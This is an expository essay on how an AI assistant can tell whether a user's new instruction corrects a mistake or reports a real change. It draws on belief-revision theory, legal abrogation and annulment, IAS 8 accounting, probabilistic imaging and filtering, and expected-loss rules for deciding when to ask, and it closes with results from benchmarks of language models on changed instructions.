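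The new section on context applies the same idea to what a model infers from earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should distinguish what a user said from what it concluded, and should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level of the chain of command. If the situation is unclear or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one with new bank details. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use don't yet fully meet these aims.

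On this account, an assistant that reads "The rate is 120" should bill at 120 from then on, because the user has ordered it to. If it suspects from the contract that 120 was the rate all along, it has good reason to mention the three earlier invoices, but the user has not ordered it to reissue them.

The two views also suit different parts of the problem. A user's order is enough to make it true that the assistant must not copy Finance. It can't make it true that the user never wanted Finance copied, because that is a claim about the past, which even the user may misremember. An assistant can therefore take the new rule on the user's authority, but it needs evidence to decide whether the old one was a mistake. The user's word is usually the best evidence available.

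## What each reading implies for past rules and past actions

The two readings differ mainly in how they treat what happened while the old instruction was in force. Legislatures and courts face the same problem when they remove a law, because people have already paid taxes or signed contracts under it. Abrogation ends a rule from now on, which lawyers call prospective or *ex nunc* effect. Annulment can cancel a rule from the start, so that the decision also applies to the time before it. Lawyers call this retroactive or *ex tunc* effect.

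### Abrogation and annulment

*Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with an Italian statute of July 2008 that suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and three other office holders while they held office. Under the Italian penal code, such a suspension also pauses the limitation period, after which the crime lapses. In the paper's hypothetical case, a prime minister is accused of having taken bribes at the beginning of 2006. If parliament abrogates the statute on 1 January 2011, the pause still counts for the time the statute was in force, so only two and a half years of the limitation period have run. If the constitutional court annuls the statute on the same day, the period is treated as never having paused, so five years have run. Annulment ends the prime minister's immunity, but it also leaves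 less time before the limitation period ends.

Annulling a statute resembles the correction reading, because a court usually annuls a statute that conflicts with a higher rule, such as the constitution, and so was defective from the start. Abrogation resembles the change reading, because a legislature can abrogate a statute that it still thinks was right for its time. The resemblance is loose, since a user who gave an order because they misread a contract still had the authority to give it.

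Maranhão and colleagues distinguish a rule's validity, which is its membership of a legal system, from its efficacy, which is its capacity to produce effects or apply during a given period. If a government suspends part of its labour law during a pandemic, the suspended rules remain valid but do not apply. Maranhão and colleagues also point out that a repealed rule, though no longer valid, may still apply to facts from before the repeal. Tamargo and colleagues imagine a judge who decides a case in 2013 about events of 2011. The legislature abrogated the relevant rule in 2012, but the rule still governs the case because it was in force when the events took place.

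The assistant in the invoice example could be in the judge's position. Suppose it forgot to send the invoice for week 3 and notices in week 5. If the client agreed to pay more from week 4, the late invoice should still be at 100, although 100 is no longer the rule. If the contract rate was 120 all along, the late invoice should be at 120.

Calling a decision an annulment or an abrogation does not settle how far back it applies. According to Maranhão and colleagues, a court may annul a rule from its promulgation or only from the date of the judgment, depending on how serious the defect is. Abrogation can also apply to the past, though only in part. In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo (2008) imagine a 2006 rule that classes people with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another that gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature lowers the limit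 to 3,000 euros and gives needy people a right to medical aid. If a court annuls the old limit retroactively, someone with an income of 4,000 euros also loses the housing. If the legislature abrogates the limit, lawyers may argue that this person keeps the housing but can't use the old classification to claim medical aid.

### Whether belief revision can model these acts

Besides revision, the AGM theory has an operation called contraction, in which an agent gives up a statement without adopting its opposite. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson compared contraction to removing a norm from a legal code and revision to amending the code. The postulate K∗2 requires the agent to accept every input. Tamargo and colleagues think this is reasonable for a newly enacted norm but can make a believer irrational.

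Governatori and Rotolo tried several ways of modelling abrogation and annulment with these tools, and none fully satisfied them. They worked in defeasible logic, where a rule A ⇒ B means that B normally follows from A, unless another rule blocks it. Suppose that A is a fact and that the code contains A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C. Annulling A ⇒ B should remove both B and C, but contracting the set of conclusions by B removes only B and leaves C without support. One can also remove everything that follows from B, but this goes too far if the code also contains A ⇒ C, since C then still follows from A.

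Operating on conclusions can even change the law when only the evidence has changed. In another of their examples, a high income leads to the top tax rate, and Nino has a high income. Withdrawing the fact about his income and rebuilding the code from the remaining conclusions produces a rule that the top rate applies whatever anyone earns.

Governatori and Rotolo next kept the old rules and added exceptions to block their conclusions. This gives the right conclusions for annulment but leaves the annulled rule in the code. Base revision changes the list of explicit rules instead of everything that follows from them, so one can delete the rule itself. This works for annulment but removes too much for abrogation, because the effects people obtained before the repeal disappear with the rule, and someone has to restore them one at a time.

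Retroactive changes cause a further difficulty. Suppose the code at first contains only the fact A. A later act adds A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C with effect from the beginning, and another act then removes A ⇒ B, also with effect from the beginning. What the code contained at the beginning now depends on which of these acts one takes into account, but a set of statements without times can record only one answer.

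This is a good argument against timeless revision, but it leaves open whether revision would work in a richer language. Lang's remedy for beliefs about the past was to revise statements that carry a time, and rules can be treated similarly. Rotolo (2010) partly withdrew the earlier conclusion in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, arguing that base revision can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and the adding of exceptions. Tamargo and colleagues, who include both Governatori and Rotolo, describe a revision operator for rules with time intervals. If a rule is effective from 2001 to 2008 and a contradictory rule arrives in 2006, the operator shortens the old rule's interval to 2001 to 2005. On the change reading, an assistant would likewise shorten the interval for the rate of 100 from "week 1 onwards" to "weeks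 1 to 3".

### A legal system with two timelines

Governatori and Rotolo's own proposal is to keep every version of the legal system and to give each version its own calendar. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, had already suggested that a retroactive change should start a new branch, so that the old history survives next to the new one. In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo write a rule as

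(r : A ⇒ B)ᵗ @ v

where r is the rule's name, t is the time from which it is in force, and v is the version of the legal system that contains it.

They illustrate the notation with a tax rule in force from 1 January. If someone's income for the previous year exceeds $100,000 at 31 January, the top rate computed at 28 February is 50%. On 15 February the legislature changes this to 30%. An employee gets a rate of 50% if she files her return on 20 January and 30% if she files after 15 February. Her income and the date of the calculation are the same in both cases, but the later return falls under a different version of the law.

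When a legislature changes the law retroactively, earlier versions of the law stay as they were. Only the current version gives different rules for past dates, and lawyers then reason as if the law had been different at that time.

Abrogating a rule in this logic replaces its content from a certain date with a "void" rule, which still exists but produces nothing. Conclusions drawn in earlier versions can carry over. Annulling a rule removes its content altogether and stops its conclusions, along with whatever depended on them, from carrying over. In the paper's example, a leads to b, b and c together lead to d, and d and f each lead to e. Annulling the rule from a to b removes b and d, but e remains because f supports it.

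Maranhão and colleagues find this machinery complex. They also object that it represents repeal by blocking a rule's effects, whereas a repealed rule no longer belongs to the system. They think it is better suited to efficacy, and the AGM approach to validity. Efficacy matters more for an assistant deciding what to do about old invoices.

### The invoices

Suppose the assistant bills the client for 10 hours a week, and each of the first three invoices was for 1,000. On the correction reading, each should have been for 1,200, so together they are 600 short. On the change reading, the client owes nothing more for those weeks.

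If the assistant took the change reading, it billed weeks 4 and 5 at 120. In week 6 the user writes, "The original rate should have been 90." The word "original" refers to the rate before the rise, so the message corrects the rate for weeks 1 to 3 and leaves the later rate at 120. An assistant that keeps only the latest value replaces 120 with 90 and bills week 6 at 900 instead of 1,200. The user loses 300 a week from then on, and the assistant cannot detect that the client overpaid by a total of 300 for weeks 1 to 3.

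A record with two timelines avoids this. Each row shows when a rate applies and also when the assistant learned of it.

| Rate | Applies to | Entered in | Replaced in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Week 1 onwards | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| 100 | Weeks 1 to 3 | Week 4 | Week 6 |
| 120 | Week 4 onwards | Week 4 | Still current |
| 90 | Weeks 1 to 3 | Week 6 | Still current |

To find the rate for a given week, the assistant looks for the current row that covers that week. This gives 90 for weeks 1 to 3 and 120 from week 4. Because the assistant never deletes a row, it can also work out what it would have answered at an earlier date. In week 5, for example, the rows that were current then gave 100 for week 2.

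The assistant would need only the dates on which each rate applied to calculate the right amounts. If it overwrote 100 with 90 for the first three weeks, it could still bill week 6 correctly, but it would have no record of why three invoices were at 100. Those invoices would look like its mistakes, although it had billed what the user ordered.

The second timeline is even more useful if the assistant misread the message in week 4, concluded that 120 had been the rate all along, and billed the client another 600. The client would then have paid 3,600 for three weeks that should have cost 2,700. The assistant needs its old rows to explain why the client should get back 900, of which 600 comes from the assistant's misreading and 300 from the user's original error.

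### Related rules and similar cases

The reading also affects other rules and other clients.

| | Correction reading | Change reading |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier actions | Fell short of what the user wanted and may need repair | Were right and can stay as they are |
| Rules derived from the old one | Derive them again from the start, unless they have other support | Derive them again from the date of the change |
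| Exceptions to the old rule | Check whether they rest on the same mistake | Were right before; may or may not limit the new rule |
| Similar cases elsewhere | Look for the same mistake | Leave them alone unless the change reaches them too |
| The old circumstances return | No reason to restore the old rule | The old rule may be right again |

**Derived rules.** If the assistant had asked for a deposit of one week's fee, it would have collected 1,000. On the correction reading, that deposit should have been 1,200, while on the change reading only a new deposit would be 1,200. But if the user had set the deposit at 1,000 in a separate instruction, a new rate would not automatically change it. Maranhão and colleagues make this point with a law that sets the age of legal competence at 14. When the legislature raises the age to 16, every consequence that depends on the definition changes too.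 But if the legislature had also written one of those consequences as a separate rule that specified the age as 14, that rule could survive the change. Before the change, the law has the same consequences with or without the separate rule, so an assistant needs to remember which rules the user gave it and which it derived.

A new instruction can also conflict with several old ones taken together. If the user has told the assistant to bill 10 hours every week and to keep every invoice at 1,000, a rate of 120 is compatible with either order but not with both. Maranhão and colleagues discuss a code in which Brasília is the capital of Brazil and the federal administration must be in the capital. A new rule then places the administration in Rio de Janeiro. As with beliefs, the new rule doesn't determine which of the old ones to give up. In the invoice case, the reading gives the assistant some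 evidence about which order to give up. On the change reading, the two orders were compatible until week 4. On the correction reading, they were never compatible at the true rate, and the user may have calculated the 1,000 from the wrong figure.

**Exceptions.** The user may also have set a rate of 80 for travel time. If this was meant as 80% of the normal rate, a correction to 120 implies that it should have been 96 from the start. If the client had insisted on 80, the correction doesn't affect it. If the rate has instead gone up, 80 was right for the earlier weeks, and the assistant has to decide whether "The rate is 120" now covers travel too. Lawyers have one maxim that later rules prevail over earlier ones, which would make the travel rate 120, and another that specific rules prevail over general ones, which would keep it at 80. Maranhão and colleagues describe such a conflict between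 a new rule that lets road operators use roadside land commercially and an older one that lets electricity companies run their lines there. No fixed principle decides between the maxims, and lawyers could also dispute which of the two rules is more specific.

Whatever caused one mistake may have caused others. A user who copied the rate from last year's price list may have done the same for other clients, so the assistant has reason to check their invoices too. If the rate changed because one client agreed to pay more, that is not evidence about what the others owe. If the user is raising every rate because costs have gone up, the assistant should change the other clients' rates too, but their old invoices remain correct.

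**A return to the old circumstances.** If the client agreed to 120 only while the project required weekend work, 100 may be right again when that work ends. Governatori and colleagues show how to represent a temporary annulment, which lasts only while certain conditions hold. An assistant shouldn't assume such a condition if the message doesn't mention one, but the end of the weekend work is a good reason to ask whether 100 applies again. On the correction reading, 100 was never the contract rate, so the assistant has no reason to ask.

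### Readings and effects can come apart

Correction usually goes with retroactive effect and change with prospective effect, but all four combinations are possible.

| | The three invoices stand | The three invoices need adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| The old instruction was a mistake | The user misread the contract but decides to let the 600 go | The user misread the contract and wants the 600 |
| The old instruction was right | The client agrees to pay more from week 4 | The client agrees in week 4 to pay more, backdated to week 1 |

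Law has examples of the less usual combinations. Italy's budget law for 2018, which Tamargo and colleagues cite, came into force on 1 January 2018, but one paragraph made certain tax rules effective from December 2017. A legislature can backdate a rule like this without thinking the earlier one was a mistake. Conversely, a court that finds a statute defective may annul it only from the date of the judgment.

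An assistant therefore has to establish separately whether the old instruction was a mistake and when the new one takes effect. A user who writes "The rate is 120, backdated to week 1" has answered only the second question. The assistant can then calculate the 600, but it can't decide whether other clients' rates need checking.

The order to bill at 120 covers only new invoices, so the assistant may know that the client owes 600 and still not have permission to collect it. The client may think the matter is closed, and the user might prefer to phone first, spread the amount over several invoices or forgo it to keep the client. The assistant cannot unsend an invoice, and sending a supplementary invoice or a credit note would be a new action with its own consequences. Without further permission, the assistant can correct its own record and tell the user that three invoices appear to be 600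 short.

A user can waive money that the client owes, but if the client has overpaid, the user can't waive the client's claim to get 300 back. The assistant still needs permission to make a refund, but it has a stronger reason to raise the matter and to follow up if the user doesn't reply.

### Errors and estimates in accounting

Companies have a similar problem when they find a wrong figure in their published accounts. Many follow the rules of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8) distinguishes three cases.

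| What the company changes | Was the old figure an error? | What happens to earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| A material error from an earlier period | Yes | The company restates them as if the error had never occurred |
| An accounting estimate | No | They stand, and the change affects only current and future periods |
| An accounting policy | No | The company normally restates them as if it had always had the new policy |

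When a company changes an accounting policy, it recalculates earlier years on the new basis so that readers can compare one year with another. Like a backdated pay rise, the change applies to the past without implying that the old terms were wrong.

Depreciation, the yearly charge by which a company spreads the cost of a machine over its life, shows the difference between an error and an estimate. Suppose a machine costs 12,000 and will be worth nothing at the end of its life. The company expects it to last ten years, so it charges 1,200 a year. After four years, the company learns that the machine will last only eight years in total.

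| | Charge in each of years 1 to 4 | Charge in each of years 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The company had misread the supplier's documents, which gave eight years | 1,500, restated from 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Ten years was a reasonable estimate | 1,200 | 1,800 |

Both rows add up to 12,000. In the second row, the company divides the 7,200 it has not yet charged over the four remaining years.

IAS 8's distinction between errors and changes in estimate differs from Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction between revision and update. An estimate may change because circumstances have changed or because the company knows more, and IAS 8 treats both cases the same way. The machine may have been bound to fail after eight years from the day the company bought it. When the company learns this, it revises its beliefs about something that has not changed, but it does not restate its earlier accounts. Under the standard,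 a wrong figure counts as an error only if the company failed to use, or misused, reliable information that was available at the time and that it could reasonably have been expected to obtain.

Instructions can be estimates too. A user who writes "Allow about 100 for each hotel night" and later "Allow 120" may have found that hotels in that city always cost more. The first figure was too low, but it was a sensible guess, and nobody needs to revisit the nights the assistant has already booked. A contract rate is different because the user could have looked it up.

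Companies can't always tell a change of policy from a change of estimate. The IASB introduced a definition of accounting estimates in 2021 partly to help them do so, according to its summary of the standard and its history, *IAS 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (2026). If the distinction is still difficult to make, the company must treat the change as a change of estimate, which leaves the past accounts as they are. This default doesn't extend to errors, so a company can't use it to avoid restating accounts that contain an error.

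Accountants have also separated finding an error from its effect on earlier accounts. According to the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, a previous version of IAS 8 allowed a company to include the whole correction in the current year's profit and leave the earlier figures unchanged. The board removed this option. The Foundation reports that some commenters on the draft had defended it, arguing that restating the past involves an unjustifiable use of hindsight.

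IAS 8 meets part of this objection by forbidding hindsight in the restatement. A company that miscalculated what it owed its staff in sick leave must correct the sum using only information it could have had at the time, so it ignores a severe influenza season that came afterwards. It must also disclose the nature of the error and, as far as practicable, the amount of the correction for each earlier period it presents, so readers can see why the figures have changed. If it can't work out the effect on some earlier years, it restates the accounts from the earliest date it can.

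A company must also not restate a period if doing so would require assumptions about what its managers would have intended at the time. The same limit makes sense for the invoices. If the rate had been 120 from the start, the client might have ordered eight hours a week instead of ten. The figure of 600 rightly uses the hours the client did order, because the assistant can correct the price of those hours but cannot know how many the client would have ordered at 120.

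## Deciding which reading a user intends

An assistant that can handle both readings still has to work out which one the user intends, and a new figure alone often doesn't settle this. Sakama and Inoue make the same point about beliefs in *An abductive framework for computing knowledge base updates*. In their framework, a program explains a new observation by looking for facts to add or delete. Their example program contains the rule that birds fly unless something is wrong with them, and the fact that a bird called Tweety has a broken wing. When someone sees Tweety flying, the program can explain this by deleting the fact about the broken wing, but the deletion is the same whether the wing has healed or was never broken. Sakama and Inoue conclude that new evidence alone can't in general show whether the world has changed, and they don't strictly distinguish revision from update.

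This is reasonable for a program that only has to work out whether Tweety can fly now, because it deletes the same fact either way. The difference would matter to someone who had paid a vet to set the wing. It also matters to the assistant with three old invoices, so the assistant needs other information to estimate how likely each reading is.

### Conditioning and imaging

To make such estimates, an agent can give each world a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. When it learns that A is true, the usual method is conditioning. The agent discards every world where A is false and scales up the others until they add up to 1 again:

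P(w | A) = P(w) / P(A), for each world w where A is true

David Lewis proposed an alternative called imaging in 1976, in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities*. The agent again takes all the probability away from the worlds where A is false, but it moves each world's share to the nearest world where A is true. A world where A is already true keeps its own share. The new probability of a world w where A is true is therefore:

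P_A(w) = the sum of P(v) over all worlds v whose nearest A-world is w

In the book and magazine example, suppose the agent thinks the two starting worlds are equally likely and then learns that the book is not on the table.

| World | At first | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book on the table | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the magazine on the table | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing on the table | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

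Conditioning makes it certain that the magazine is on the table, as revision did. Imaging leaves the probability at one half, which corresponds to the lack of any belief about the magazine after update. Imaging also moves each world's probability independently of the other worlds, much as U8 requires of update.

Lewis assumed that every world has a single nearest A-world (a world where A is true). Gärdenfors later let a world divide its probability among several equally near A-worlds. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) treats conditioning and imaging as special cases of one method, in which each world distributes its probability among A-worlds. Conditioning fits this method if each world where A is false divides its probability among all the A-worlds in proportion to their existing probabilities.

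Several researchers, including Dubois and Prade (*Belief Revision and Updates in Numerical Formalisms*, 1993), treat imaging as the probabilistic form of update. Rens and Meyer (*Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging (Technical Report)*, 2017) consider it an open question whether imaging is revision or update, and point out that Lewis never assigned it to either. Gärdenfors called it a general method of revision because it gives a result even when A had a probability of 0, where conditioning would have to divide by zero. The table example supports treating imaging as update, but only for inputs that fit what the agent already believes.

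### Mixing the two results

The agent still has to choose between the methods. Rens (2016), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, lets it hedge by giving each piece of information a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is higher the more the information seems to result from an event rather than to describe an unchanged world. If the weight is the same in every world, the agent's new belief is:

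(1 − weight) × revised belief + weight × updated belief

Rens tries this on a version of Boutilier's example, in which a book may be on the patio. The agent believes with probability 0.67 that the book is on the patio and dry, then learns that the grass is wet. With a weight of 0, that probability stays at 0.67. With a weight of 1, the agent considers what may have made the grass wet, and the probability that the book is on the patio and wet rises from 0 to 0.51.

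Setting the weight is the hard part. According to Rens, an agent can be fairly sure that something has changed if it has just acted and sees the effect it expected, whereas it should treat information from another agent as news about an unchanged world. The second suggestion doesn't suit an assistant, which hears about both corrections and changes from the same user. Even a person can't always tell which has happened. Someone who takes off dark glasses after an hour and finds the day duller than expected may not know whether the weather has changed or only their eyes have. Rens would give both explanations equal weight in that case, but leaves open how an agent can tell in general.

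Mixing also suits beliefs better than actions. If the assistant thinks the client is equally likely to owe 600 or nothing, it shouldn't send a bill for 300, which would be wrong on both readings.

### Tracking a want that can change

An agent can calculate the weight with a filter, a procedure that keeps a running estimate of something hidden that may change. Engineers use one kind, the Kalman filter, to track moving objects. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade developed a qualitative version of it and contrasted it with updating by imaging. Imaging moves probability straight to the worlds that fit the new information, whereas a filter first predicts what may have changed and then takes the new information into account.

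Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, apply this idea to what a user wants. They describe the user's preferences, circumstances and constraints as a hidden state, which the assistant sees only through what the user says and does. The assistant's belief about this state changes in two steps:

1. In the change step, the assistant works out how each state it considered possible may have developed since the last message.
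2. In the evidence step, it multiplies the probability of each resulting state by the chance that a user in that state would have sent the new message, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

If z is a possible state now and y a possible state before, both steps fit into one formula, where ∝ means "equal after rescaling":

new belief in z ∝ P(message | z) × Σ P(z | y) × old belief in y

The sum runs over all earlier states y. Lu and colleagues use the formula to explain how an assistant's memory should respond to evidence. Their system does not compute it, because exact calculation over ordinary-language conversations is intractable.

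The hidden state has to include both the current rate and whether the earlier rate was right. A filter that tracked only the current rate would arrive at 120 on either reading, so it would not help with the invoices.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a user's instruction about a rate is wrong from the start with probability 0.2. If it is wrong, the user notices with probability 0.3 each week and tells the assistant at once. If it is right, the rate changes with probability 0.02 each week, and the user reports the change in the week it happens. These invented figures illustrate how to compare the two readings.

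For the first contradicting message to arrive in week n as a correction, the instruction must have been wrong, the user must have missed the error for n − 1 weeks, and the user must then have noticed it. For the message to announce a change, the instruction must have been right, the rate must have held for n − 1 weeks, and it must then have changed:

correction in week n: 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.3

change in week n: 0.8 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.02

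The probability that a message is a correction is the first of these numbers divided by their sum.

| Week of the message | Correction | Change | Probability that it is a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0600 | 0.0160 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.0206 | 0.0151 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.0144 | 0.0148 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.0133 | 0.15 |

The same four words are probably a correction in week 1 and a change in week 10. People tend to find errors early, whereas a correct rate is about as likely to change in one week as in another.

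Running the filter week by week gives the same answer. By the start of week 4, three weeks without a complaint have lowered the probability that the instruction was wrong from 0.2 to 0.084.

| Possible state in week 4 | Before | After the change step | Chance of the message | After the evidence step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 was wrong all along | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 100 was right and still is | 0.916 | 0.898 | 0 | 0 |
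| 100 was right until this week | 0 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.42 |

The calculation assumes that if a user gave a wrong rate, the true rate doesn't change before they notice the error. It also treats the new figure as equally likely on both readings, which isn't always reasonable. If the old rate was 1,000 and the new one is 100, a mistyped extra zero is a better explanation than a 90% price cut.

Prompt reporting is another strong assumption. Suppose instead that a user whose rate has changed remembers to mention it with probability 0.3 each week, starting in the week of the change. The probability of a correction then rises to 0.93 in week 1 but stays at about 0.15 in week 10. The change reading also no longer implies that the old invoices are right. A rise that the user mentions in week 10 may have taken effect in week 7, so some of the old invoices may be wrong even though the original instruction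 was right.

The result depends most on how closely the user checks. If the user notices an error with probability 0.05 a week instead of 0.3, the probability that the change is a correction is 0.38 in week 1 and 0.32 in week 10. If nobody looks at a figure from one year to the next, the age of the instruction is weak evidence of whether it was right.

### Cues and their limits

The user's message usually contains more than a number, and the assistant can add this to the calculation through the odds, meaning the probability of a correction divided by the probability of a change:

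new odds = old odds × P(cue | correction) / P(cue | change)

Suppose a user writes "from now on" in 60% of the messages that announce a change and in 10% of those that correct a mistake. The phrase divides the odds of a correction by six, which lowers its probability from 0.79 to 0.38 in week 1 and from 0.58 to 0.19 in week 4. If the user writes "I meant" in 40% of corrections and 2% of changes, that phrase multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability in week 10 from 0.15 to 0.78.

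"From now on" is weaker evidence than it seems, because it specifies when the new rule starts, not whether the old one was a mistake. A user who misread a contract and decided not to pursue the missing 600 might well write, "From now on, bill them at 120." "I meant" is better evidence of a mistake but doesn't specify what the assistant should do about it. "Actually, make it 120" could be either a correction or a change of mind.

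A stated reason is often more informative. "Sorry, I was looking at last year's price list" identifies a mistake, and "They signed the new contract on Monday" identifies a change. But a reason can also explain how the user knows something without showing how long it has been true. A user could naturally write "I checked the contract, and it's 120" about an old contract or a new one.

The assistant may also know of an event that the user doesn't mention. An amended contract in the user's inbox, for example, favours the change reading if the amendment could have changed the rate, but not if it only covers delivery dates. A relevant event can also prompt a correction. A user who opens the file to negotiate next year's rate may notice that this year's has been wrong since January, so the negotiation makes both readings more likely. If the assistant knows of no relevant event, that is weak evidence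 of a correction, because the assistant sees only part of the user's affairs.

The user may have accepted earlier results, which the calculation already includes in the simplest form, as weeks without a complaint. Explicit approval seems stronger, but it depends on what the user compared the invoice with. Someone who misread the contract as 100 will approve an invoice at 100. Such approval shows that the assistant carried out the instruction, but not whether the instruction was right. If the client compares the invoices with the contract, the client's silence is better evidence, but mainly when the possible error is an overcharge, because a client who is undercharged has less reason to say so.

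When several cues point the same way, the assistant can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the cues are independent given the reading. People who write "I meant" often write "sorry" as well, so counting both in full would make the assistant too confident.

### When to ask

The assistant could settle the matter by asking, "Was the rate 120 from the start, or has it gone up?" Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely the assistant is to misread the message, how much harm a misreading would do, and how much the question would inconvenience the user.

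Let p be the probability that the message is a correction. An assistant that treats it as a change is wrong with probability p, and one that treats it as a correction is wrong with probability 1 − p. Multiplying each probability by the cost of that mistake gives the expected loss of each guess. The assistant would make the guess with the smaller expected loss, so it should ask if a question costs less than that:

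cost of asking < the smaller of p × (cost of missing a correction) and (1 − p) × (cost of a false correction)

Lu and colleagues use expected loss in a similar way to judge what an assistant should keep in memory. The rule for asking assumes that the user answers correctly and in time.

In week 4, a missed correction would cost the user 600, so the expected loss from guessing "change" is about 350. A false correction would send the client a wrong bill for 600. If the user puts the damage from that at 1,000, the expected loss from guessing "correction" is about 420. Asking a question that takes time and attention worth 5 to the user is clearly better than either guess. By week 10 the probability of a correction has dropped to 0.15, but a missed correction would leave nine invoices 200 short each, so guessing "change" still has an expected loss of more than 270. Strong evidence for one reading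 therefore doesn't always justify skipping the question.

The timing matters more when less is at stake. Suppose the instruction concerns the layout of a weekly report, and a misreading carries a loss of 20 either way. Asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a misreading is above one in four. Using the probabilities calculated above, the assistant should guess "correction" in week 1, ask in weeks 2 to 8, and guess "change" from week 9 onwards.

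If both readings would lead the assistant to do the same things, a misreading does no harm and the assistant has no reason to ask which one the user meant. For example, the user might change the rate before the first invoice goes out, when no other rule or client depends on it.

### A default that suits both readings

Instead of guessing or asking, the assistant can bill this week at 120, leave the earlier invoices as they are, and tell the user that those invoices are 600 short if the rate was 120 all along.

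| What the assistant does | If the rate has gone up | If 100 was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a change and says nothing | No loss | The 600 goes unbilled |
| Assumes a correction and bills the 600 | The client gets a wrong bill | No loss |
| Applies 120 now, leaves the old invoices and flags them | The user reads a note | The user reads a note, and the 600 goes out later |
| Stops and asks | The user has to answer before work continues | The user has to answer before work continues |

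If the assistant leaves the old invoices alone, it can still bill the 600 later. The note prevents the user from losing 600 without knowing it. If reading the note costs the user 1 and the delay costs another 5 when the message was a correction, the default has an expected cost of 3.9 in week 4. That is less than the 5 for a question, mainly because the user can read a note when convenient.

The default depends on the user reading the note. If nobody does, the result is the same as assuming a change and saying nothing. The default also fails when waiting does harm. If the client closes its accounts for the year on Friday, or a wrong standing payment goes out every night, the assistant should ask straight away instead of leaving the past alone. The default doesn't help when the two readings imply different next actions either, as they did over whether to send Legal the monthly report. The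 assistant then has to ask or choose the mistake that is easier to undo. That would usually mean holding the report back for a day, because sending it can't be undone once Legal has read it.

Leaving past actions alone also means not reversing them automatically when their cause disappears. Sakama and Inoue imagine someone who reserves a seat for a concert on Friday evening and cancels it because of a meeting with a client. On Friday morning the client calls in sick. An earlier method by Alferes and colleagues restores a fact once whatever overrode it no longer holds, so under that method the seat would count as reserved again. Sakama and Inoue object that cancelling the meeting doesn't bring the reservation back. An assistant could mention that the evening is free, but before buying another ticket it would need a reason to think the user still wants to go.

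### The cost of too many questions

An assistant that asks about every new instruction fails in another way, because people delegate work to avoid thinking about each step, and constant questions return much of that work to them. The rule for asking can underestimate this burden because it is applied to one question at a time. A single question may have a burden of 5, but the tenth in a morning probably has a higher one.

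Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. Suppose a tired user answers wrongly one time in five and the assistant follows the answer. In the report layout example, asking in week 4 would reduce the chance of a misreading from 0.42 to 0.2. With 20 at stake, that reduces the expected loss by about 4.4, which is less than the loss of 5 from asking, so the assistant would do better to guess.

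This objection is a reason to consider the full burden of asking, but it is much weaker when the stakes are high. Even an irritated user would probably rather answer a question than have a client receive a wrong bill for 600. For smaller matters, the assistant can send its notes together once a week, or ask the user for a standing rule, such as whether to review old invoices whenever a rate changes.

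The wording of a question also affects how many questions the assistant has to ask. A user can answer yes to "Are you sure?" under either reading. The answer to "Should I adjust the first three invoices?" settles what to do about the money, but not whether the user made a mistake that might affect other clients. If only these invoices matter, that answer is enough. Otherwise, the assistant should ask whether 120 was the rate from the start.

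The assistant also learns from the answers to early questions how often this user makes mistakes and how quickly the user notices them. It can then replace assumed figures such as 0.2 and 0.3 with ones based on experience. An assistant that always guesses learns much less, because it finds out about a misreading only if someone complains.

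## How language models and their memories handle changed instructions

An assistant has to detect that an old instruction no longer applies before it can determine whether the new one corrects it or reports a change. Most experiments on language models test only the detection step. Researchers give a model a task over several messages, change a detail along the way, and check whether the answer fits the new detail. The models they used are weaker than the best ones available in December 2026, so the differences between conditions matter more than the absolute scores.

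### Changes within one conversation

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Intent-Eval, a benchmark of 414 tasks in which a model has to call software tools, write programs, query databases or solve school mathematics problems. In one of the mathematics problems, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, so the chef spends $300. The user gives the number of bags, their weight and the price in separate messages. After the message about the four bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways. The table gives the mean accuracy of eight models over all 414 tasks.

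| Condition | What the user does next | Right answer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | Moves on to the next fact | $300 | 55.4% |
| Clarification | Asks two questions about why the number of bags matters | $300 | 51.0% |
| Rejected change | Suggests two bags, then says to ignore this | $300 | 47.4% |
| Accepted change | Suggests two bags, then agrees to the change | $150 | 49.9% |

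The models get 91.7% right when the user states the whole original task in a single message, and 90.9% when a single message states the revised task directly, so the revised tasks are not much harder.

The largest loss by far, 36 percentage points, comes from spreading the task over several messages. Some of it may come from how the researchers divided the tasks. Five of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B, solve either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks when nothing interrupts the conversation. Such similar scores from such different models suggest that some of the divided tasks were unclear.

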